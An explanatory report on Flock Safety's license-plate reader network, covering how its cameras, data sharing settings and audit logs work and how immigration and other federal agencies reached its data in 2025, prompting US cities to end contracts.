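# Why US cities dropped Flock Safety cameras after immigration agencies used their license-plate data

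## How Flock's cameras and shared database work

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that makes automated license plate readers (ALPRs), which use cameras and software to photograph passing vehicles, convert their plates to text and store the text with the time and place. It leases the cameras to police departments, businesses and neighborhood associations. The records go into one central database, and police customers can let other police search their records. In 2025 reporters and researchers found that local officers were searching the database on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, and that Flock had given several federal agencies direct access in a pilot. City councils began to end their contracts that year, and many more did so in 2026. Much of the dispute was about who could search whose cameras and what record each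 search left.

*Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026) traces the company to a string of break-ins in the Atlanta neighborhood of Garrett Langley, an electrical engineer. Langley built a simple plate-reading camera, recruited two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd, and launched the business in 2017. Homeowners associations were the first customers and still made up more than 40% of the business four years after the launch, according to Fortune (2026). Police contracts came to dominate only later.

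Reported figures for Flock's size vary by date and source. In March 2025, Flock Safety's *Accelerating Innovation* (2025) reported more than 5,000 communities and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, the first of the disclosures, repeated the 5,000 figure that May. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), a state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, put the total at nearly 90,000 cameras as of July 2025. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, gave a figure of more than 80,000 in 49 states that October. By July 2026, Flock Safety was claiming over 6,000 communities and had readers in all 50 states, though Gioino still reported 5,000 communities and 49 states a month later. The number 5,000 also appears as a count of police agencies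 rather than communities, as when Flock gave it to Axios (2026) in April. Marlow, a lawyer at the national ACLU, later wrote of more than 120,000 plate readers.

### From a passing car to a stored record

A Flock reader usually sits on a pole beside the road. It can run on solar power and connects over the mobile phone network, so it needs no wiring. Flock Safety combines infrared with motion activation because infrared alone misses cars with paper plates or no plates.

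The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia described how the cameras work in its *Opinion and Order* (2026), which decided a suit by two drivers over the 176 Flock cameras that police run in Norfolk, Virginia. Each camera there photographs nearly every vehicle traveling in one direction, day and night. Software reads the plate and adds what Flock calls a Vehicle Fingerprint, a description of the vehicle's make, type, color and distinctive features such as a roof rack or bumper stickers. Under Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy*, the full record contains two images (plate and vehicle), the plate number and state, the vehicle's characteristics, the date and time, and the camera's location. The camera holds its data briefly and then sends it, encrypted, to storage that Flock rents from Amazon Web Services.

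By Flock's own figures, its system captures over 98% of plates and converts them to text with over 96% accuracy (Lieberman, 2026, *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*). If the second figure is a rate per plate, up to four in every hundred reads contain an error. Under Flock's policy, officers should check the computer's reading before they act on it.

The system also checks each plate against hot lists of wanted plates. ACLU researchers found in an early study of Flock that it checked every plate against state police lists and the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's main criminal database. Police can add their own lists, for example to find a missing person. When a camera photographs a listed plate, officers with access to that camera immediately get an alert with the time and place. To find earlier sightings, they search the database.

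How far back a search can go depends on the retention period. Through 2025 Flock deleted records after 30 days by default, though customers and state laws could set another period. Norfolk moved to 21 days in mid-2025 under a new Virginia statute, while Gioino reports that the Los Angeles police contract guarantees five years. In August 2026 Flock cut the default to seven days. Colwell (2026), a Flock executive, explains in *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?* that an automatic rule in Amazon's storage erases each file when its period ends, after which neither the customer nor Flock can recover it. Colwell lists exceptions for legal holds and for records that a customer has a duty to preserve. Deletion also does not remove copies that officers have already downloaded, and the Norfolk court noted that police could keep those long after the originals were gone.

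Flock's plate records contain no names or addresses, as the company points out, but police can get from a plate to a person in one more step. In Washington state, UWCHR explains, the licensing department's database links a plate to its registered owner, and the plate readers show where the car has been. In the Norfolk case, the city's cameras photographed one plaintiff's vehicle about 475 times and the other's about 325 times over four and a half months in early 2025. Yet the cameras stood in only 75 clusters and covered a very small part of the city's roads.

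### Searching, and sharing in order to search

An officer signs in through a web page or phone app and searches by full or partial plate, vehicle description, or both. A witness's description of a dark SUV with a roof rack may be enough to start a search. The officer can also view every photograph that one camera took in a given period. UWCHR lists other reported functions, including flagging repeat visitors to an area and identifying vehicles that often appear close together.

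How far a search reaches depends on other customers' settings. Flock calls the cameras and data of one customer, such as a police department, a network. Each network has an administrator who decides which outsiders may search it. Langley described the administrator's options in June 2025, in Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025).

| Setting | Who else can search the customer's cameras |
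|---|---|
| No sharing | Nobody |
| One-to-one sharing | One other agency, which the customer names |
| Radius | All agencies within a chosen distance, such as 10 miles |
| Statewide | All agencies in the same state |
| National Lookup | All police customers that have also switched it on, by complete plate number only |

New customers start with data sharing turned off. Administrators can approve requests from other agencies one at a time or have the system accept them automatically. Businesses and neighborhood associations can give police access to their cameras but cannot search police cameras. In Norfolk, police had access to 43 of these private cameras in addition to the department's own 176. Flock Safety says that since August 2025, federal agencies can get access only through one-to-one sharing.

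To search the national pool through National Lookup, an agency must add its own cameras to it. Training material that the ACLU of Massachusetts obtained from police shows that an administrator turns on both searching and sharing by selecting "Enable National Lookup". Flock presents the tool as a way to find missing people and pursue traffickers across state lines, and a wide pool is plainly better than a narrow one for that purpose. But a small department with ten cameras loses access to tens of thousands of others if it chooses not to share its own.

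In August 2025 Flock told the office of Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, that 75% of its police customers had enrolled in National Lookup. Wyden (2025) published the figure that October in a letter to Langley and suggested two causes: the rule that departments had to share their own data to search other departments' data, and Flock's incorrect assurance to customers that the Department of Homeland Security had no access. The letter does not separate their effects, though the rule alone gave departments a strong reason to join. By June 2025 Flock had disabled National Lookup for California, where state law forbids sharing the data out of state.

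The ACLU of Massachusetts read Flock's template contract as giving the company a license to disclose an agency's data to other police for investigations, even if the agency had restricted sharing in the software. Boston's police department appears to have rewritten the template to remove that right. The ACLU cites no case in which Flock used the clause to override a customer's settings.

### Search reasons and audit logs

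Before running a search, an officer has to enter a short written reason. Langley said in a June 2025 statement that this is required "every time", but by default the text box accepted anything. Wyden's office examined 11.4 million nationwide searches from a six-month period, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had obtained through a records request. In more than 14% of them, the reason was just the word "investigation", with no case number. Until August 18, 2025, however, if an agency chose the option to require case numbers from its officers, those officers did not have to give any reason when they searched other agencies' cameras. Flock removed the option shortly after Wyden's staff asked about it.

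Flock later replaced the text box with a drop-down menu. The ACLU objected that a menu merely gives officers a list of acceptable answers, accurate or not. The menu makes entries easier to sort, but the software cannot check whether an officer chose the real reason. In 2025, a department that owned cameras could set stricter rules for its own officers but could not control the reasons that officers elsewhere entered when they searched its data.

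Flock records searches in two kinds of log. The organization audit lists searches by an agency's own staff, while the network audit lists searches that outside users ran on the agency's cameras. In the logs that the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) collected in 2025, both kinds showed the user, the user's agency, the date, the period searched, the number of networks and cameras covered, the plate, the reason, any case number and any filters such as vehicle make. Flock says it keeps these entries permanently. The photographs are deleted after a few weeks, so the log is often the only lasting evidence that a search took place.

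Each nationwide search adds an entry to the network audit of every agency it reaches, so one town's log can show searches by police across the country. This also makes the logs enormous. A Massachusetts department released one with over 450,000 searches from 30 days in the spring of 2025, far more than its staff could review by hand.

Some agencies also run a transparency portal, a public web page where they post their sharing settings and sometimes a reduced search log. Each agency decides what its portal contains. *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from the anti-camera campaign site Have I Been Flocked?, describes the portal logs as heavily redacted, with a code for each user, the date, the number of cameras and the reason for the search.

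Even the full logs have large gaps. They do not record results, so a reader cannot tell whether a search found the car. They give the number of networks a search covered but do not identify them. The police in Renton, Washington, had a list of 91 organizations that shared data with them one-to-one, but their organization audit contained searches across as many as 6,511 networks. National Lookup would explain the difference, but UWCHR could not confirm this because the logs do not show whether a search used National Lookup or one-to-one sharing. If an officer ran a search as a favor to someone else, the log shows this only if the officer typed it in.

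Flock has since removed more information from its network audits. Starting December 11, 2025, the audits left out officers' names, license plates and vehicle descriptions, according to a police reply to a records request quoted in Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. In January 2026 Flock told customers that it would also remove the open-text reasons for searches, in an email that appears in Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*. The company said it was protecting officers and active investigations. A city can still see which agency searched its cameras, but it now has to ask that agency which officer ran the search and for which car.

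### An entry in the log

Several of the reasons officers typed are abbreviations for federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the parent of ICE and of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the border and includes the Border Patrol. ICE has a deportation branch, Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), and a criminal branch, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which has traditionally pursued crimes such as drug trafficking and child exploitation. But UWCHR cites reports that HSI's investigations division, some 90% of its staff, has been assisting with deportations since January 2025, so a search "for HSI" is no longer clearly part of a criminal case.

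Suppose a car passes a police camera in Mukilteo, Washington. The camera photographs it, and the plate, description, time and place go into the database. A week later, an officer in Dallas enters the complete plate number, a 30-day period and a reason for the search. If both departments have switched on National Lookup, the officer gets the Mukilteo photograph and any others of the car from enrolled departments around the country. Nobody in Mukilteo has to approve the search, and the only notice the department gets is a new line in its network audit.

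Santa Cruz Local's *A guide for California reporters and researchers* describes one such line in Mukilteo's audit, which records a search that Dallas police made at 2:41 a.m. one New Year's Day with the reason "ICE+ERO". The line does not show whether any camera had photographed the car or whether an ICE agent had asked for the search. The reporters first found the search in the log of Capitola, a small California city whose police had blacked out the reason. They recovered the reason by matching the agency and time with Mukilteo's entry.

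## May to July 2025: local police are found searching for ICE

In the spring of 2025, police in Danville, a small city in eastern Illinois, answered a public records request by releasing the network audit for the Flock cameras they lease. The audit logged millions of searches made from June 1, 2024 to May 5, 2025. The researchers who had requested it found more than 4,000 searches in which the officer's typed reason contained a word connected with immigration. They gave the files to 404 Media, a technology news site, on condition of anonymity. 404 Media reported on May 27 that state and local police around the country were looking up cars for ICE, which had no contract with Flock.

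Anyone could request such a log. In February, an anonymous user of the records website MuckRock had asked Danville for its audits from June 1, 2024 onward (e, 2025, *FOIA Request*), and the police sent them as spreadsheets. In answer to another request from the same user, the department wrote that outside police could get access to Illinois plate data only if they affirmed that they would never use it to enforce immigration law. The department added that it had not audited its own compliance with the state law behind this rule.

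Most of the officers in the log probably had no interest in Danville. When Dallas police ran a series of searches for "ICE+ERO" on March 6, 2025, they searched 6,674 networks with 77,771 devices at once, including Danville's. The Barbed Wire, a Texas news site that did its own review of the data, pointed out that the Danville log is incomplete. If an officer in Houston searched only Texas cameras, the search would not appear in it.

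### What the 4,000 lookups can prove

The researchers classified lookups only by the reasons officers typed, which included "immigration", "ICE", "ICE+ERO", "illegal immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". Some of these almost certainly referred to immigration enforcement. According to The Barbed Wire, the Texas Department of Public Safety gave reasons such as "ICE Operation", "ICE Support" or "illegal immigration" for all 50 of its searches in 2025.

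Other entries are harder to interpret. Many of the 4,000 listed HSI as the reason, and 404 Media warned that these searches may have had nothing to do with immigration. The Kentucky Center for Investigative Reporting's *Louisville police share data with national immigration dragnet* (WKYU, 2025) later counted about 1,700 immigration-related searches in the Louisville police log for the first half of 2025. That count left out nearly 4,000 searches marked HSI, which would have more than tripled the total. It also excluded a sheriff's office in Lowndes County, Georgia, where "ICE" meant the Interstate Criminal Enforcement unit. Even the word "immigration" can be misleading. The Missouri State Highway Patrol told 404 Media that it had typed the word after a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking.

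The keyword method counts only searches in which officers typed particular words, so it also misses some searches done for ICE. An officer who helped ICE but typed only "investigation" is not among the 4,000. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) told the Wisconsin Examiner that the reason consisted only of dots in 22,743 of the 11.4 million nationwide searches in EFF's files. One Wisconsin sheriff's office had typed just "f" 806 times. Nobody can say how many of these searches were for ICE, so the 4,000 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the ICE searches that reached Danville's cameras.

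The number of searches in the log is not a count of people, because officers often search for the same car several times. The log also leaves out results, so an entry doesn't prove that ICE arrested or deported anyone. When the Kentucky reporters asked Louisville police for any case files that drew on one account's "Immigration" searches, the department said it had none.

Lookups that mentioned ICE occurred under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but every lookup in the Danville log that gave "immigration" as its reason came after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. According to The Barbed Wire, Texas agencies ran 91 of the flagged searches in the last seven months of 2024, nearly 70% of them for HSI. In the first four months of 2025 they ran 216, about four times as many a month, and more than 83% had reasons such as "immigration" or "ICE+ERO".

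Louisville's log covers a longer period and supports the same conclusion. The reporters found around 750 searches from March 2022 to the end of 2024, compared with the 1,700 in the first half of 2025. A single department in Hoover, Alabama, had run three-quarters of the earlier searches. Flock was adding customers throughout, which would have raised the numbers under any president, but customer growth is unlikely to explain a rise of about thirteenfold in the monthly rate.

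### Favors and task forces

404 Media called this "side-door" access, because ICE got data from a system it could not access itself. UWCHR later used the same term for searches that local officers run on a federal agency's behalf. Such help is legal in much of the country. Under the 287(g) program, ICE can delegate immigration enforcement to local police, and the Trump administration was urging departments to join. But officers in places that allow such help were also searching cameras in states and cities that forbid it.

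Danville's mayor, Rickey Williams Jr., said that "what is being alleged is not happening", and its police chief said that his own officers were not searching for ICE. The chief may well have been right about his officers, but other departments had run the lookups in question on Danville's cameras, and he did not answer follow-up questions about those searches.

Other Illinois departments explained their searches. Glencoe police said they ran theirs after an informal request from HSI about a criminal matter. Evanston police had been helping HSI catch a suspect in a nationwide retail theft ring. Elsewhere, the officer who ran the search belonged to a task force, a unit in which local police work alongside federal agents. All of these departments said the searches had nothing to do with immigration status.

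Reporters in Virginia asked police there similar questions. WHRO's *Fed's hidden immigration weapon* (2025) traced about 50 of the flagged searches in the Danville log to five Virginia counties.

| County | Reason typed | Explanation given to WHRO |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfax | "DHS case assistance" | Not a county officer; possibly a federal task force using the shared system |
| Stafford | "Assist DHS" | Help with a DHS criminal case |
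| Loudoun | "HSI 03192025" | A tip about prostitution at a massage parlor |
| Isle of Wight | "cbp" | A drug case, run by an investigator on a CBP task force |
| Chesterfield | "ICE fugitive" and others | Three of six searches made at the request of immigration authorities |

Only Chesterfield said that immigration authorities had asked for searches, and its spokesperson described the target as a "criminal alien" with multiple convictions. The departments' explanations are plausible and fit the caveat about HSI. But the departments had a reason to give them, since Virginia agencies had publicly posted a ban on using Flock for immigration enforcement. The logs contain too little information to verify the explanations.

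Emails in 404 Media's *Emails Reveal the Casual Surveillance Alliance Between ICE and Local Police* show how such favors worked. In 2021 an HSI analyst in Medford, Oregon, sent two plate numbers to an analyst at the city's police department, who ran them, replied "Here you go" and offered to look further back. Three years later the police analyst asked the same HSI contact to run plates through the federal database of border crossings. In other emails, analysts from several Oregon departments listed their surveillance tools and offered to run searches for one another. Medford police said that the emails showed a single lookup for DHS and that they could not quickly establish its purpose.

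Local police kept running searches for immigration agents after the May report. In June 2025, according to a local blog that UWCHR cites, HSI agents and others emailed police mailing lists in western Washington to ask for Flock searches, and officers from several departments ran them. UWCHR also found that a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches marked "ICE" on May 23, four days before the Danville story. The searches covered 89 networks. Washington law restricts such help, and UWCHR concluded that the searches almost certainly broke it.

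### Borrowed passwords

In some cases no local officer ran the search. The Danville log contained a lookup from Palos Heights, a Chicago suburb, with the reason "immigration violation". In May the suburb's police chief, Mike Yott, told 404 Media that the lookup came from an officer on a task force of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal narcotics agency. He did not know its purpose and suggested that the case might be about drugs and the reason poorly worded. 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras* reported on records that the news outlet Unraveled and a 404 Media reader later obtained. They showed that a DEA agent had used the officer's password in late January 2025, without the officer's knowledge, to look for a person suspected of an immigration violation.

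The police chief of nearby Oak Park found what appear to be the same searches in her own department's log. Johnson (2025), in *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)*, counted 28 from Palos Heights on January 27 and 28, among more than 171,000 statewide searches that month. Since June 2024, Oak Park had allowed only Illinois agencies to search its cameras, to prevent uses like this one, but these searches got through because the login belonged to an Illinois department. By late June 2025, Oak Park had stopped other Illinois agencies from searching its cameras without the chief's approval.

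A larger case in Louisville became public that November. Between February 28 and March 13, 2025, one detective's account was used for 27 searches marked "Immigration" and 123 marked "ERO". The day after the last search, federal officials announced the arrest of 81 immigrants in an operation coordinated from the city. The police department at first said that the "Immigration" searches concerned crime and that it had found no misuse.

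In December it reversed itself. WKMS's *A DEA agent used Louisville's Flock camera database for immigration searches* (2025) reported that an internal investigation found that the detective, who served on a DEA task force, had given a DEA agent his password before 2025 for their joint drug cases. After the Trump administration authorized the DEA to do immigration work, the agent used the password for immigration searches without telling the detective. The DEA did not dispute the findings but said the agent had not known of the city's policy. The department disciplined the detective and a lieutenant, and it demoted an assistant chief for disobeying orders and withholding information from the chief. Neither the log nor the investigation connects the searches to any of the 81 arrests, although the timing suggests a possible link.

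Police in Richmond, Virginia, had given direct access to their license-plate readers to an analyst at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), who asked for it in February 2025 to help with local investigations. In March the ATF's mission expanded to include immigration enforcement. The analyst searched for 49 plates, 14 of them for immigration cases, according to the Richmond Police Department's *ATF Access to RPD License Plate Readers Terminated* (2025). The ATF maintained that every search involved criminal activity and that nobody had been caught solely through the readers. Richmond ended the access in June and barred all federal agencies from its system.

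The password cases expose a weakness in the logs as evidence that does not show up in keyword counts. An audit names the account that ran a search, but in Palos Heights and Louisville, agents were using someone else's account. Reporters noticed only because the agents had typed their real purpose. A Houston-area intelligence center has since told officers to be "as vague as permissible" when giving reasons for their searches, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*.

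### The abortion search in Johnson County, Texas

Within days of the Danville story, 404 Media published *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman*, about a search unrelated to immigration. On May 9, 2025, an officer in the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks to trace one woman's movements over a month. The officer entered the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Texas bans nearly all abortions, but Cox and Koebler found the entry in the logs of police in Washington state and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

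The sheriff, Adam King, said that the woman had given herself an abortion and that her family feared she would bleed to death. He said deputies wanted to get her to a hospital and had searched nationwide to cover every possibility. The cameras had recorded her car in Dallas, but he said deputies reached her two days later by other means. Flock adopted the sheriff's account and said she was a missing person who had never been under criminal investigation.

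Documents that EFF later obtained contradict much of this. In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective called the case a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The woman's partner had made the report more than two weeks after the abortion, and the affidavit mentions neither a worried family nor blood at the house. Deputies collected the pill packaging and asked the district attorney's office about charging her, but prosecutors told them that Texas law did not allow it. A week after the search, she came to the sheriff's office to report her partner for choking her and threatening her with a gun. Deputies questioned her about the abortion and read her text messages before they learned why she had come. Prosecutors later charged him over the assault.

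The sergeant who ran the search later said he had been worried about the woman's safety. In a report dated June 5, he wrote that colleagues had told him of a large amount of blood and that he feared her partner had hurt her and her children. He may have meant it, but he wrote the report nearly a week after the story broke, and he did not explain in it why he had typed "had an abortion" as his reason for the search. Flock has since stressed, in a reply quoted in 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*, that the authorities said she could not be charged. That is correct, but they learned it by asking prosecutors during the death investigation the sergeant was working on.

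One of the logs that recorded the abortion search belonged to police in Mount Prospect, Illinois. Oak Park's chief reported that it also contained 262 immigration-related searches from 2025. Illinois law prohibits sharing plate data for either purpose. On June 12, Flock Safety introduced a filter that withholds Illinois data when the reason typed for a search contains a term suggesting a use the state prohibits. The filter would presumably have caught the word "abortion" in the Johnson County search, but probably not if the deputies had typed "death investigation", their own name for the case.

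## August to October 2025: direct federal access is found

When Flock introduced its filter for Illinois data in June 2025, the public dispute was still about local officers who ran searches as favors. Flock had not disclosed that the Border Patrol already had its own account and was using it to search Flock's cameras.

In August 2025, the Denver television station 9News found the first sign of direct federal access in police records it had requested from Loveland, Colorado, which showed that Loveland was sharing its plate data with the Border Patrol. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Loveland Police sharing access to license plate reader data with Border Patrol* summarizes Flock's reply. The company said that the Border Patrol was not a customer or on the nationwide network, and that immigration agencies had no direct access. It said that Loveland had entered a one-to-one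 sharing arrangement, and that Flock was still trying to learn when and how it began. Denver police then cut off Loveland's access to Denver's 111 cameras, according to the coalition's *Denver cuts off Loveland’s access to Flock license plate-reading camera data*.

On August 19 Flock changed its story and acknowledged an unannounced program that gave the Border Patrol an account from which it could invite police departments anywhere in the country to share their data one-to-one. The acknowledgment came in 9News's second report, part of which appears in beSpacific's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, an excerpt from a 404 Media article. Loveland had accepted its invitation, and a spokesperson said that other agencies had too. But the spokesperson still maintained that the Border Patrol was not on the national network. If so, agents could have searched only the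 cameras of departments that had accepted their invitations.

404 Media published its article on August 25, with evidence that seemed to contradict that claim. Logs from three police departments showed that CBP, the Border Patrol's parent agency, regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, roughly every camera Flock was then reported to have. One of the departments said it had not known it was sharing data with CBP. In a passage UWCHR later quoted, 404 Media wrote that "functionally, there is no difference" between Flock's nationwide network and the cameras CBP could reach.

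Police in Boulder, Colorado, had National Lookup switched on until June 2025, and Boulder Reporting Lab (2025) found more than 100 Border Patrol searches before then that included the city's network. In February the police chief had assured council members that city policy prohibited using its data for immigration enforcement. In June Boulder limited its sharing to about 90 Colorado agencies, and the department later conceded that it could not speak for how any other agency had used Flock. One of those agencies was the Loveland police department, which had let the ATF use its account for searches related to ICE.

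### Flock's admission and Wyden's letter

On the day of the 404 Media article, Flock's chief executive wrote in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that the company had run "limited pilots" with CBP and HSI to help them fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. He conceded that Flock had "communicated poorly", that some of its public statements had been inaccurate, and that it had never built separate permissions for federal users. Flock had paused all federal pilots the week before.

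It is unclear how much Flock's management had known. The Illinois secretary of state, whose office had been auditing a sample of 12 local agencies, announced the same day that CBP had accessed Illinois data. His press release, which Citizen Newspaper Group printed as *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*, described the CBP pilot as one "which Flock leadership was unaware of". Langley did not address this in his statement, though he wrote that Flock had gone through its audit logs to get a full picture.

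In September Flock officials confirmed to Wyden's staff that the company had given four federal agencies access that year: CBP, HSI, the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), which investigates crimes involving the Navy. Wyden made this public in his October 16 letter to Langley. He wrote that CBP's access had included the National Lookup tool, although Flock's spokesperson had denied this in August, and argued that Flock's search filters were easy to evade. Flock told his office that "due to internal miscommunication" it had wrongly informed customers that it had no relationship with DHS.

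The table shows the search counts that Flock Safety gave Wyden alongside the pilot dates it later published in *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026).

| Agency | Dates of the pilot, from Flock Safety | Searches, from Wyden |
|---|---|---|
| NCIS | January 2 to April 5, 2025 | No figure |
| HSI | March 3 to May 1, 2025 | About 175 |
| CBP | May 9 to August 24, 2025 | About 200 |
| Secret Service | Not listed | No figure |

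Flock calls its list a full timeline of its federal pilots but does not explain why the Secret Service is missing. The list includes earlier pilots for the FBI, the National Park Service in Tennessee, and the ATF in Louisville and Nashville. The two ATF pilots ran until May 19 and June 23, 2025, so they overlapped for months with the ATF's new immigration duties. Wyden's four agencies were therefore not the only federal agencies with trial accounts that year.

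The dates for HSI also differ from what Flock first told the public. In August, the news agency AP understood from Langley's statement that Flock had paused the HSI and CBP pilots the previous week. According to the later list, the HSI pilot had ended in May. A sharing report from police in Yakima, Washington, supports the May date, since it already marked HSI's account "Inactive" on May 19.

### Seventeen agencies in Washington

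UWCHR's study of Washington state, published on October 21, gave the most detailed account of the Border Patrol's access. In July, the researchers had begun asking 48 law enforcement agencies that used Flock for logs of searches by their own officers and by outsiders, and for lists of the agencies with which they shared data one-to-one. The report gives the number of agencies that supplied records as 31 in one place and 35 in another, and its appendix lists 31.

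Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release their network audits, arguing that the audits were not public records because staff had never looked at them. Sedro-Woolley said it had no reports to release because it had never run them. The researchers could therefore examine outside searches at only 22 of the agencies in the appendix, many for just a few months, so their counts are minimums.

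UWCHR classified federal access by how the federal agency obtained it. It called direct one-to-one sharing "front-door access." At least eight local agencies had listed the Border Patrol as a sharing partner at some point in 2025: the Benton County sheriff's office and the police in Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima.

Back-door access meant that the Border Patrol had searched a network whose owner had not explicitly authorized it. UWCHR found this at ten police departments, in Black Diamond, Centralia, Chehalis, East Wenatchee, Eatonville, Ellensburg, Grandview, Mukilteo, Prosser and Renton. Renton's sharing list, for example, contained no federal agency and no agency from outside Washington. Yet its network audit for June 23 recorded two Border Patrol searches with the reason "usbp". (The third of UWCHR's categories, the side door, covers the searches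 by local officers that had come to light in May.)

The groups of eight and ten agencies add up to the 18 reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Border Patrol, ICE tapped into Washington police surveillance systems*. UWCHR counted 17 agencies whose data the Border Patrol searched, and the appendix explains the difference. The 17 exclude Arlington and Sunnyside, which shared with the Border Patrol, because UWCHR never obtained the logs that would show whether the Border Patrol searched their cameras. They include the Yakima County sheriff's office, which had Border Patrol searches in its log but had not yet released its sharing list, so the researchers could not assign it to either group.

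The logs of the Douglas and Kittitas county sheriff's offices and the Lynnwood, Mount Vernon and Olympia police contained no Border Patrol searches. (The report's text says "at least six" agencies had none but names only these five, and the appendix has no sixth.) Douglas County and Lynnwood had immigration-related searches by other police forces. The other three had neither kind, and UWCHR noted that all three appeared to limit access to agencies in Washington. This is clear for Mount Vernon and Olympia, whose logs cover January to July, but less so for Kittitas County, which released only one month of logs and whose sharing list, according to the appendix, included agencies from outside the state.

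Other records soon added to the 17. RANGE Media's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* (2025) found Border Patrol searches in the Spokane County sheriff's log, and The Daily Herald's *Records* (2025) found them in Lake Stevens and Marysville.

Dozens of Border Patrol users ran the searches in UWCHR's logs. The first search was on May 9 and the last on August 24, the same dates Flock later gave for CBP's pilot. The agents' reasons ranged from "immigration" to "narcotics trafficking" and "money laundering", and some typed only "investigation" or "targeting". Phil Neff, who worked on the study, told the Seattle Times that the researchers had not confirmed whether the searches were for immigration enforcement. The Border Patrol did not answer the newspaper's questions.

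EFF analyzed more than 12 million searches nationwide and concluded that the Border Patrol had used Flock extensively for immigration enforcement. It also found that agents had searched for people who objected to that work. In June, they searched three times for a vehicle and gave the reason as "Portland Riots". They ran another seven searches for the plate of a driver who had raised his middle finger at Border Patrol vehicles carrying detainees and then allegedly braked in front of one of them. Their reasons for those searches included "assault on agent", and prosecutors charged the man in federal court.

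### Two explanations for the back door

UWCHR considered two explanations for how the Border Patrol had gained access to the ten departments' license-plate data. Flock might have given the agency access to its national system without the departments' consent, as 404 Media had concluded, or the departments might have opted in to National Lookup without realizing that this would give federal agents access. The records UWCHR received did not show whether any Washington department had opted in.

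Evidence from elsewhere favors the second account of how federal agencies gained access. Neff himself called National Lookup "the most likely explanation we've heard". Renton and Auburn both found the setting on and disabled it after the researchers contacted them. In Syracuse, New York, a police official said Flock had told the department that CBP had reached its cameras through the national search tool. Flock's own list of changes for August 2025 says it removed all federal organizations from the statewide and national lookup networks, which means they had been in them.

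Yakima's records also suggest that some Border Patrol searches may not have depended on direct sharing, even at agencies that shared data directly. The city's one-to-one sharing with the Border Patrol began on May 19 at 6:03 p.m., but its network audit includes Border Patrol searches from before that date. Agents must have had another way to search the data, probably National Lookup.

Lynnwood fits less well, because none of the searches in its log came from the Border Patrol, although UWCHR found that the agency's searches peaked in July and August. Lynnwood's cameras went live on June 29. By the police chief's account, the department turned National Lookup off nine days later and left it off, except on a couple of days when an analyst switched it on and off to take screenshots. Agencies outside Washington ran more than 100,000 searches on the city's network in 11 days. The Daily Herald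 attributes the lack of Border Patrol searches to the cameras' late start, but CBP's pilot still had eight weeks left when they went live. Perhaps agents limited their searches to other areas that week, or ran very few.

It is unclear how the Border Patrol got access to Spokane County's data. Sheriff John Nowels told The Spokesman-Review that he had made sure his data was "locked down" in May, after the news of the Texas abortion search. But RANGE Media found Border Patrol searches in his log up to June 23, the last day it covered. If National Lookup was off by then and the county was not sharing data directly with the Border Patrol, agents had a route that nobody has described. It is more likely that the setting was still on. The sheriff's office could not say when it had turned the setting off, and as of late November it had not released the sharing settings that RANGE Media requested in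 August.

The two accounts are compatible, and how the agencies got access is a separate question from who consented to what. Troy Smithmeyer, the police chief of SeaTac, Washington, combined both accounts at a council meeting (Sinclair, 2025). He said his department had turned on National Lookup to follow suspects across state lines and had recently used it to rescue a trafficking victim taken to California. Flock, he said, had then let HSI and the Border Patrol into the same pool under a pilot he knew nothing about. By his account, the department chose to share nationally, but at a time when Flock was telling customers that DHS had no access.

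Flock disputes that anyone lacked a choice. Its chief legal officer, Dan Haley, called UWCHR's report "full of inaccuracies and misconceptions" and said the company never shares customers' data without authorization, according to a Seattle Times story that Government Technology republished as *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. The company also says its technology contains no hidden back door. That may well be true, but UWCHR used the phrase to mean access that a customer had not explicitly approved, which doesn't require a secret entrance in the software. A department that ticks a box to share with "all" police has technically authorized the search, but whether it authorized the Border Patrol depends on what it could reasonably have known about which agencies "all" included.

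Police chiefs say they could not have known. Andy Illyn of Mukilteo told The Daily Herald that he learned of the federal searches only from UWCHR's report, after federal agencies had searched his network more than 1,000 times. Flock had written to customers in August, but he said the message read like a notice of system updates and never mentioned a pilot with CBP. Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel replied that it was inaccurate to say departments had shared data without their knowledge, because Flock never enrolls an agency automatically. Lewbel's reply covers the decision to turn on National Lookup but not Illyn's complaint that Flock failed to tell him who else had joined.

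UWCHR lists Auburn and Lakewood among the eight agencies that shared data directly with the Border Patrol, yet police in both cities told the Seattle Times that they had not given it permission. A Flock representative told SeaTac's council that Washington agencies had accepted the Border Patrol's requests. If an administrator had set the software to accept requests automatically, a department could have granted access without anyone there reading the request. Neither city's records establish that this happened, and someone may instead have approved the request by hand and forgotten it.

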